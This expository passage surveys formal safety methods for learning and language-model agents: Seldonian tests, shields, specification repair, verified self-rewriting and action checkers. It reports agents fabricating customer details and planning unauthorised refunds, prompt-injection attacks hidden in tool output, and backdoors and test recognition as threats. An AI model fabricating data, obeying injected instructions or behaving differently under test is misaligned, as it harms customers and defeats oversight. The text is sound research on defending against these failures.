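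Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the data. With unlucky data the algorithm may return an unacceptable policy, but the chance of this is at most δ. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy that promises a high reward and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate a bound on the candidate's bad behaviour. If the bound is acceptable, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the agent keeps its old policy.

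The data must be split because an algorithm that compares thousands of policies on the same flights will find some that look safe by luck. The second part plays no role in choosing the policy, so that kind of luck doesn't affect the test.

The data can come from the old policy, so nobody has to fly the candidate to test it. Suppose the drone now takes the short route on half its flights, and a candidate policy would take it on 80 per cent. To estimate the candidate's risk, a technique called *importance sampling* counts each short flight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each long flight 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If 49 of 1,000 held-out flights ended in a collision, all on the short route, the estimate is 49 × 1.6 / 1,000, or about 0.078. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard statistical bound, then adds a margin of

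1.6 × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of flights. For δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.062, so the test can only establish that the risk is below 0.14. With a limit of 0.10, the algorithm returns "no solution found", although the candidate is probably acceptable. With 10,000 flights and the same estimate, the margin falls to 0.020 and the candidate passes at 0.098.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The standard learning algorithm's reward penalised low blood sugar, yet the algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The researchers also predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too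 low for women, while the Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with about 95 per cent probability.

These results show that the test can be strict without blocking all learning. But the insulin trials used a simulator, and the method assumes that future patients resemble those in the data. It also can't detect bad behaviour that the user never thought to measure, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge.

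### Error allowances over many updates

A test with a small error probability becomes less reassuring when the agent takes it every week. Suppose each update has a 1 per cent chance of passing although its collision risk is too high. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad update in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634,

or about 63 per cent. The true figure may be lower, since 1 per cent is only the maximum for each test. If the errors are not independent, it may also be higher.

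The remedy uses the fact that the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent. A designer who wants a total of at most 5 per cent over 100 updates can allow 0.05 per cent for each. If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the allowance for update number k can shrink as k grows:

δ_k = 6·δ / (π²·k²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these allowances never add up to more than δ, however long the agent goes on learning. With δ = 0.05, the first update gets about 3 per cent, the tenth 0.03 per cent and the hundredth 0.0003 per cent. *RECREG* suggests the same series for dividing a limit on risk among the steps of a task with no fixed end.

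The smaller allowances require fewer extra flights than one might expect. If collision-free flights are the only evidence that an update's collision risk is below 1 per cent, the first update needs about 350 flights and the hundredth about 1,260. All 100 updates together need about 107,000 flights. Equal allowances would need only about 76,000, so it is better to fix the number of updates in advance where possible.

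Each update needs fresh test flights, because reusing the old ones would let earlier test results influence later candidates. The 5 per cent refers only to mistaken test results, so a policy that rightly passes may still crash on almost one flight in 100.

### Shields built from estimated probabilities

A shield avoids repeated tests of the policy, but its guarantee may fail when the agent revises the environment model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address this case in a June 2026 paper. They calculate the ranges of possible probabilities for their robust shield with a standard statistical method, the *Clopper-Pearson interval*. If a simulated drone collides on 5 of 100 passes by the building, the 95 per cent range for the risk per pass is 0.016 to 0.113. At the top of that range, flying in and out of the corridor has a risk of 0.21. This worst-case risk falls to about 0.13 after 1,000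 passes with 50 collisions, and to about 0.11 after 10,000 passes with 500 collisions. A shield with a limit of 0.10 would still keep the drone out, although the true risk is 0.0975. Because the true risk is so close to the limit, the drone would need more than 100,000 passes before the shield allowed it in.

Each range could be wrong, and the probabilities of error add up, as they do for the updates. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent in a model with 10,000 transitions, each range may have an error probability of only 0.0005 per cent, so the ranges have to be wider. Samples also can't prove that a transition never happens, so a designer has to know in advance which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

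The shield controls risk through a *violation budget*, which is the remaining probability with which the agent is allowed to break the rule. At each step the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to every state that could follow. Even under the worst probabilities in the ranges, the probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget.

In the earlier example with two equally likely districts, each short cut has a collision risk of 0.10 and the overall limit is 0.05. Before the drone learns the day's district, it can assign a risk of 0.10 to the east and 0 to the west, which averages 0.05 and permits only the eastern short cut. Suppose instead that the chance of an eastern delivery is only known to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case is 0.6, so the risk assigned to the east can be at most 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083, and the drone may take the short cut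 on at most 83 per cent of its eastern flights.

This shield's soundness follows from the budgets. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk still achievable from that state, so a state in which the drone has crashed needs a budget of 1. The average budget starts at or below the limit and never rises. The probability of a crash therefore cannot exceed the limit, because the crashed states alone would then push the average above it.

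The shield is also optimal in that it lets the agent earn as much reward as the best policy that is safe for every probability in the ranges. This holds exactly only if the calculated minimum achievable risks are exact and the shield's model includes everything a safe policy might depend on. For example, if the model doesn't distinguish a loaded drone from an unloaded one, the shield may block a policy that is safe only because it treats them differently. If the calculations are approximate, the loss in reward has a stated bound.

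An agent may still fail to find the best policy that a shield permits. *RECREG* compares its own simpler shield with ProbShield, which similarly divides up a risk budget but needs exact probabilities. In a grid world with bombs, agents averaged a return of 26.3 with *RECREG*'s shield and 19.0 with ProbShield. ProbShield makes the agent choose budgets as well as actions, so the agent has more to learn. The comparison comes from *RECREG* itself, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution.

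### Violations before there is enough data

None of these guarantees covers the flights that produce the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action, all from a simulator. Without a simulator, a drone would have to fly through the corridor 10,000 times to get the range above, and would collide about 500 times. Records of earlier flights are safer to use, but they cover only what the earlier policy did. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained in the main corridor and then discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it.

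With too few samples, the ranges may be so wide that no shield can satisfy the limit, as happened in a version of Pac-Man with slippery floors. The system then cannot start, which is inconvenient but safe. In the same experiments, a shield that treated its estimates as exact could always start, but it often broke the limit with small or moderate samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit, and their agents earned more reward as the samples grew. But each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, far too few to confirm a risk of 1 per cent, so the support for the robust shields comes mainly from the proof.

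*RECREG* lets the agent learn the model while it works. It trains one policy to earn reward and a second, the *backup policy*, only to avoid harm. Before each action, the shield estimates the risk of taking that action and then following the backup policy. If the risk is too high, the backup policy takes over. When these estimates are right, the guarantee holds whatever the first policy does, so that policy can go on learning.

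The estimates are right only after enough experience, however. If the probabilities are unknown, the theorem requires a number of visits to every combination of state and action that grows in proportion to

(H/ε)²·|S|·log(|A|·|S|/δ),

where H is the number of steps that the shield looks ahead, ε the permitted error in the risk, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and δ the permitted chance of failure. For 12 steps, an error of 0.01, 100 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 1.3 billion visits for each combination. Before that point the shield may let unsafe actions through.

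In practice the method needs far less. *RECREG* reports that its agents met the required safety level in almost all of the small test environments, and most of the exceptions were in the larger ones. The main results cover the last 100 episodes of training, so they give little evidence about harm at the beginning, when it is most likely. An engineer who needs safety from the first flight has to start with a cautious model or a trusted simulator.

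Another approach, *safe policy improvement*, starts with a policy that is already acceptable. The agent keeps a set of models that fit its data and adopts a new policy only if that policy does at least as well as the old one under every model. As Delgrange notes, these methods need extensive data and do not yet scale to general environments.

### Repairing a specification when its assumptions fail

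More data can narrow a range, but it can't help when something happens that the model has ruled out. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) starts with specifications of the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system provides these guarantees". Once an assumption is false, the shield's behaviour is undefined.

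The main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield has no permitted action.

The method has four steps:

1. A monitor detects that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
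2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A second program checks whether the system can still provide all its guarantees. If it can't, the learning program weakens those too.
4. The second program builds a new shield.

In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane. The method provably produces guarantees that the system can meet and a shield that covers the agent's current situation.

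Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held and tested them where it did not. With the adaptive shield, agents satisfied the repaired rules in every test. A fixed shield that enforced both original rules worked throughout training but failed every test. Two constrained methods discussed earlier, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also followed the rules in training but succeeded in only about 1 per cent of tests. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification passed every test too, but earned a lower reward, about −1,018 compared with −765 for the adaptive shield.

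In a second experiment, a submarine's oxygen ran out faster than its specification assumed. The repair dropped some of the requirements to visit certain depths but kept the rule that oxygen must never reach zero, as most people would choose to do. However, the theorem guarantees only that the new rules are achievable. In the mine, an agent can satisfy the new rules while the water keeps rising, as long as the methane persists. An engineer can at least read and review the changes.

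The repair begins only after the assumption has failed, which may be too late. A pump can often wait for a new shield, but a drone whose wind limit proves wrong in a gust may have less than a second. Repairs can also be slow for large specifications.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

An agent that can rewrite itself may change its learning algorithm, its tests and even its shield. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, an agent that may replace any part of its program, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now will yield more reward than continuing to search for a better one. It searches for these proofs while it works, using axioms that describe its code, its hardware, its goal and what it knows of its environment.

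The rule is reliable only if the axioms are accurate, because a machine with a wrong model of the wind could prove that a dangerous rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are also extremely hard to find for useful programs, and the design remains largely theoretical. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system with a similar name, evaluates its rewrites on coding benchmarks instead, so it depends on the quality of those benchmarks.

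A further difficulty arises if the new program will also act on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent needs the principle that whatever T proves about safety is true. But *Löb's theorem*, from 1955, shows that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that T already proves. The agent doesn't know in advance what its successor will need to prove, so it can't justify trusting the successor in general.

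A stronger system can prove that T is reliable, so the agent could use the stronger system and give its successor T. But the successor would then have to give its own successor an even weaker system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013, and later researchers have found partial solutions.

The obstacle of trusting another program's reasoning disappears if the agent can prove safety without relying on that reasoning. For example, a drone could replace its entire planning software but keep the same shield. The proof would then have to show only that every command still passes through the shield, however the new planner chooses them.

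### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify self-rewriting agents. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

To see why, suppose a perfect checker could determine, for every drone program, whether it will ever fly into the building. For any program Q, we could write a drone program that stays on the ground while it runs Q and flies into the building if Q finishes. Running the checker on this drone program would then show whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

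The theorem therefore rules out a checker that takes any program as input and always answers correctly. Engineers have still proved properties of many particular programs, and a checker can avoid wrong answers if it is allowed to say "don't know". An agent that installs only the rewrites such a checker approves will miss some safe improvements, but it will never install a program that violates the checked property. Programmers can make approval likely by writing the program together with its proof. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. For a neural network of fixed size, the questions in the previous section can always be answered in principle, though finding the answer may take too long.

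### Proofs that hold for every setting of the weights

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that a language model writes and improves. The model, called the planner, writes a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program can call neural networks and other language models, which nobody can verify directly, so each call has a *contract*, a condition that every output must satisfy.

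Ordinary code checks each output against the contract. If an output fails, the code queries the network again with the reason for the failure. After a fixed number of failures, it uses a *fallback*, simple code that the verifier has proved will satisfy the contract. For a drone near a wall, the contract might limit its speed so that it can still stop in time, and the fallback could cap the network's proposed speed at that limit. The contract holds whatever the network's weights are, so training can change them freely.

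*SEVerA* has four stages. The planner proposes guarded calls, then writes a program that uses them. The verifier checks the program against the user's specification and sends it back if the proof fails. Training starts only after the proof succeeds, and it adjusts the networks to earn more reward and to satisfy their contracts without the fallback.

A small example shows how the proof can survive training. The task is to recover an unknown formula from noisy data, given that its value is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for larger x. The planner proposed

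y = a·x^d,

with contracts that keep a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. For x below 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger value, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, a larger exponent gives a larger value, so x^d is at least √x. Since a is at least 1, every permitted choice of a and d satisfies the specification. Training then settled on a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23·x). The verifier had rejected an earlier proposal, a straight line, because some permitted settings violated the bounds.

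Banerjee and colleagues report no violations of the specifications on any of their benchmarks. The agents also did better than their rivals:

| Task | *SEVerA* | Best comparable result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the annotations a verifier needs to programs (HumanEvalDafny) | 97.0% | 86.9% |
| Turning word problems into mathematical expressions (GSM-Symbolic) | 66.0% | 44.7% |

*SEVerA* completed 52.6 per cent of simulated airline customer service tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. It did better than Agent-C, an earlier system for enforcing rules on agents, even when Agent-C used the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rules seem to help by removing bad programs before training.

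An agent can follow its rules and still fail its task, as the airline agent did on nearly half its tasks. A fallback can also satisfy a contract without doing anything useful, as in the annotation task, where it returns the original program unchanged.

The guarantee also depends on parts that *SEVerA* does not verify, including the code that checks the contracts and the axioms about library functions. If the airline's rule checker encodes the refund policy incorrectly, the agent can break the policy even though its proof is valid. The planner does not need to be trusted, because the verifier checks whatever it writes. But the planner must not be able to change the verifier, the specification or the checkers, so the agent can improve itself only within limits that people have set.

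## Specifications and checks for language-model agents

In most agents built on a large language model, the model reads a request, chooses one action, sees the result and then chooses the next, so there is no complete program for an engineer to verify in advance. Proving which actions the model will choose isn't feasible, because network verifiers already have difficulty with transformers a millionth of its size. The company that deploys the agent often can't inspect the model's weights, and the supplier may replace the model at any time.

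An agent's actions are much easier to check. It acts through *tool calls*, short structured commands such as refund(order 17, £40), which ordinary software carries out. A checker placed between the language model and that software can inspect each call without information about why the model produced it. Such a checker resembles a shield for reinforcement learning, but it usually has no model of the environment, so it can check the next call but can't predict the call's consequences.

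Some researchers check whole plans instead. In the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 methods work before the agent acts and 8 work while it runs. Most of the 15 need a fixed workflow, but many agents decide what to do as they go.

### One refund request

Suppose a shop has the rule "confirm the customer's identity before giving a refund". Let "verified" be true when an identity check succeeds and "refund" when the agent pays. The formula ¬refund U verified has the same fault as the first corridor rule, because it requires an identity check in every conversation, even one about opening hours. The corrected version is

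(¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund.

Conversations end, so in the checker G means "at every step until the conversation ends". The automaton for this formula starts in "unverified", moves to "verified" after a successful identity check, and moves to "violated" if a refund comes first.

A customer asks for £40 back on order 17, and the agent proposes the refund. The automaton is still in the "unverified" state, so the checker blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. The agent asks the customer for an email address and postcode, and a lookup tool finds a matching account, which moves the automaton to "verified". When the agent proposes the refund again, the checker permits it.

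The formula still has gaps. After one successful identity check, it permits a refund on any order, including somebody else's. A better rule would require the verified customer to be the one who placed the order. Also, if "verified" is true whenever the lookup tool finds an account, the agent could satisfy the rule with details the customer never gave.

### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider. The software evaluates the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

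People write the rules, and a programmer usually writes each condition as a Python function. Nobody proves that these functions are correct. For example, one rule lets a household robot pour water only onto objects on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. The rule protects a laptop, but it would also stop the robot from filling a bucket that nobody had listed.

In tests on a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every dangerous task in ten categories. Without them, the robot completed up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks in a category. The rules modestly reduced the share of safe tasks it completed, from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the results provide little evidence about dangers that nobody anticipated.

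The rules were less precise for an agent that writes and runs code. Across 750 risky requests, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged attempts and judged 58 of them harmless, about one in six.

OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, which flagged 87.26 per cent of the risky code. For the household robot, its rules caught only 70.96 per cent of the dangerous cases, though 95.56 per cent of the cases they stopped were dangerous.

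### VeriGuard

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds formal proof to the checks on an agent's actions. The user states a rule in plain language. A language model then writes a *policy function*, Python code that allows or denies an action, and a contract stating what must be true before and after the function runs. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It tests the function and then uses Nagini, a Python verifier, to try to prove that the function meets its contract. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises its work.

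For the refund, the contract could say that the function returns "allow" only if "verified" is true and the amount is no more than the price paid. The proof would cover every possible amount. But when the agent runs, a separate call to a language model sets the value of "verified" based on the conversation. If the model sets it to true because a customer falsely claims to have passed the identity check, the function allows the refund and the proof remains valid. A model also writes the contract, so Miculicich and colleagues say the user must check it by hand.

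VeriGuard was tested on attacks that try to take over an agent, for example through instructions hidden in a tool's output. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average 50 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the language model. With VeriGuard, none succeeded. A simpler defence, which asks a language model whether an action breaks the policy, also stopped every attack. But agents finished more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard, 85.1 per cent compared with 68.3 per cent with the simpler defence, when both used Claude Sonnet 4.

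It is unclear how much formal verification contributes to VeriGuard's results. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. Verification could still matter for inputs that the benchmark doesn't include.

The response to a violation had a large effect on the results with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
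|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of actions into logical formulas. As the model generates a tool call, Agent-C checks the call against the rules using an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. If the call would break a rule, the model goes back and generates a different call.

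In a comparison by Agent-C's own developers, agents complied with the rules 100 per cent of the time with Agent-C and 82.27 per cent of the time with AgentSpec. The 100 per cent figure measures compliance with the rules as written, so a refund that satisfied a badly written formula would count as compliant.

### Refusing valid actions or admitting bad ones

A stricter checker blocks more bad actions but usually blocks more good ones. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this trade-off for shell commands, the typed instructions that many agents use to operate a computer. The test set had 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones. The checker examines a command's syntax, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program's help text lists the command's options.

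| What the checker examines | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, plus options written out in full | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| The same, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All options except an ambiguous type | 95.8% | 7.0% |

Every wrongly refused command used a real option that the checker had failed to find in the help text. The test set contained no invalid options of the ambiguous type, so skipping that type appears to be a pure improvement even though it could let invalid options through.

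Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, which is probably far more than an agent would produce. If only 100 of 10,000 commands were invalid, the checker in the last row would catch 96 of them and refuse 693 of the 9,900 valid ones, or about seven false alarms for each error caught. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program-name check, and giving a warning when an option looks wrong.

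Edits to computer code show the same trade-off. When an agent identified the lines to replace by number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit overwrote the wrong lines without an error message in 99.1 per cent of tests. If the agent instead quotes the text to be replaced, the software can refuse the edit when it finds no clear match. A cautious version of this method misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51 per cent of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98 per cent for a more lenient version.

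These checks only test whether an action is valid, so a harmful action can pass. A correctly written command passes even if it deletes the wrong folder, and a refund with a real order number and a sensible amount passes even if the customer isn't entitled to it. Preventing harm requires a rule about what the agent may do, and someone has to translate that rule from plain language into a form that can be checked.

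### Translating rules into logic

A language model might translate the refund rule as

G (refund → F verified).

This is a valid formula with the right terms, but it only requires that an identity check eventually follow every refund, so the agent could issue the refund before checking identity.

Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck in the field. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax in 96.1 per cent of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8 per cent. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right in 34.2 per cent. These are older models, and the benchmark tests descriptions of problems, not safety rules, so newer models may translate a refund policy much better.

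The figures are higher for temporal logic, where one tool produced correct formulas in 44.4 to 86.11 per cent of cases, depending on how it resolved ambiguities. At 86 per cent, a set of ten rules would have only about a 22 per cent chance of being entirely correct if the errors were independent. A wrong formula can also make matters worse by giving false reassurance when a checker finds no violations.

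### How strong the evidence is

One system in the review, ProbGuard, estimates risk instead of checking each action against a fixed rule. It learns from records of earlier runs how often an agent moves from one situation to another. It then uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the current run will become unsafe, and intervenes if that chance is too high. In a study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, while the agents still completed 80.4 per cent of their tasks. The method needs records from similar tasks, and someone still has to define which situations are unsafe.

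Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine principal claims in the field with GRADE, a system from medical research. They rated seven "very low", the lowest rating, and two "moderate". The seven include the Planetarium figures and the 100 per cent compliance reported for Agent-C and AgentSpec. A very low rating means that larger studies would probably find a substantially different figure, better or worse, not that the claim is false.

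The review itself has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and three of its authors later screened the results of a repeated search and found 11 relevant papers it had left out. The review also started each claim's rating at "high" and lowered it for each weakness. GRADE normally starts this kind of evidence at "low", which would have lowered the two moderate ratings too.

### Blocked actions and safe completion

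The share of bad actions that a checker blocks is a poor measure of how useful the agent is. Suppose an agent handles 100 refund requests and completes 80, breaking a rule in 30 of them. A checker then blocks all 30 violations. If the agent gives up on those requests, it completes 50 safely, the same number as without the checker. If it corrects its mistake in 20 of them, it completes 70 safely.

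*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated airline and retail customers under written rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. It tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, with three runs of each.

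Each model ran in three setups: alone, with a planner and a checker, and with a planner and a checker that also had explicit safety rules. The same model played every role, so the checker was a language model following instructions. The experiment therefore tests the effect of blocking actions, not of formal verification.

| Model and tasks | Completed alone | Completed safely alone | Completed with a checker and explicit rules | Completed safely with a checker and explicit rules |
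|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The checker intercepted up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke a rule. Yet the safe success rate was below 5 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, task type and working method, and 5.3 per cent in the other. In many of the unsafe runs, the agent used identifying details it had made up instead of getting them from the customer or the records.

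The two results are compatible because a single missed violation makes a whole run unsafe. The checker also had little chance of detecting made-up details because its instructions required it to approve every search for a customer's record.

In the experiment, the safe success rate was never lower with a checker than without one, and the agents also made up details when nothing was blocking them. These results don't support Dantas and colleagues' claim that enforcement reduces safe completion by leading blocked agents to look for other unsafe routes. The checker's clearest drawback was the extra computation, since agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text with it.

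Sah and colleagues report that agents rarely recovered after a block. GPT-OSS-20B completed the task in 21 per cent of blocked airline runs, and recovery was close to zero in retail. The retail figure for this model is based on only three cases in which the checker cited a safety rule. The agents also failed most tasks without being blocked. Across both models, they succeeded in 18.7 per cent of runs with a rejection but no tool error, and in 21.3 per cent of runs with neither. Much of the low recovery rate may therefore reflect the agents' general weakness.

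In one airline run, the checker worked as intended. A customer wanted a full refund and claimed to have booked 10 hours earlier, but the airline's record showed the booking was more than 24 hours old and no longer refundable. The model planned to issue the refund anyway. After the checker rejected the plan, the agent explained the policy and transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark counted this as a success because refusing the refund was correct.

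### Do the results apply to larger models?

Sah and colleagues did not test much larger models, which they say might recover differently. Their results also varied considerably for the same model. In a separate set of retail runs with the same limit on conversation length, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2 per cent of tasks, compared with about 21 per cent in the main experiment.

Dantas and colleagues found no study replicating the figures, but they cite two with related results. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of its tasks while following all the safety rules, even though no checker blocked its actions. In the other, an agent designed for safety did much better than ordinary agents on the same tasks, so the gap depends partly on the agent's design.

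The most relevant evidence on larger models comes from Agent-C, whose developers also tested airline and retail tasks. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-5 completed 66.1 per cent of tasks without Agent-C and 70.6 per cent with it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* counts a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so its completion rate is close to the safe success rate. The rules were different, and a strict search for made-up details might have lowered both figures. Still, both are so far above 5 per cent that a safe success rate below that level is probably specific to small models.

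Larger models still need checking. Without guardrails, agents that used leading commercial models complied with Agent-C's rules only 80.56 per cent of the time on average. Dantas and colleagues name two of these models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both now have successors, for which there are no comparable figures.

Sah and colleagues propose a check for made-up details that doesn't depend on the model's size. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code would confirm that every identifier in the call had appeared in an earlier tool result. A practical version would also have to accept details from the customer's messages, since the first lookup has no earlier result to draw on. None of the 38 studies in the review had built such a check.

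## Whether formal guarantees can reach general AI

Every proof described so far concerns something narrow, such as a steering network, a grid world or a refund. In 2024, seventeen researchers proposed extending such guarantees to AI systems that may be more intelligent than people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

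- The *world model*, their term for an environment model, describes how the AI's outputs would affect the world.
- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can check the certificate for themselves.

The AI can remain a black box. In the version that attracted the most attention, the AI only proposes actions, and a *gatekeeper* allows an action if the verifier can certify it.

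Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: a probabilistic model that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
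| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The drone would score quite well. The corridor rule is a Level 3 specification, and two expert-audited wind probabilities make a Level 3 world model. The model checker's 0.0975 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, which is Level 9. The 299 clean flights reach only Level 1 or 2, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least Level 8 for a strong guarantee. However, a high grade for one part can't make up for a fault in another, such as wrong wind figures.

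### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a very capable system. They note that models may recognise tests and that conditions may change after release. Someone could also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. Attackers also look for inputs that testers missed. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although testers had examined it for months.

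One of their examples overstates what testing can show. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without human intervention, they would conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But by the rule of three, that record supports only a rate below three in a million miles at 95 per cent confidence.

They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system as well as testing it, but a weaker one for formal proof, because engineers achieved the improvement with approximate calculations and generous safety margins.

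### Provably safe systems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the seventeen, had made the stronger claim, in the title of their 2023 paper, that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

Their plan, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Engineers would prove from the laws of physics that simple devices, such as sensors and memory, meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. They would then build larger systems from these devices and combine the proofs. Possible products include a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Where possible, verified programs would replace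 neural networks.

Omohundro restated the case in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, apparently by Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen. He argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness. He concludes that any method that works against them must use proofs.

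This argument also makes partial proofs look less reassuring, because an AI that can find every bug in a program can presumably also find where the world model is wrong.

### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom the essay quotes, objects that a proof can only concern a simplified description of the world. He points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. He adds that predicting physical events would also require detailed data about the starting conditions.

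*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that a model is never a perfect copy of the world, but replies that it doesn't have to be. The model can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows everything that could really happen and probably some things that couldn't. The earlier proof about the drone between two walls works this way. It assumes only a range of starting positions and a limit on the gusts, so nobody has to know the exact starting position or predict the gusts.

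The difficulty is finding a model that is both sound and useful, since no flight would pass a check that allowed for gusts of any strength. The essay gives the example of a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned in a simulator, which used three extra springs to approximate the soft rubber on the bat. The robot could beat most people, so the approximation was useful. But the essay acknowledges that the approximation had no certified error bound, so it is not an example of a sound model.

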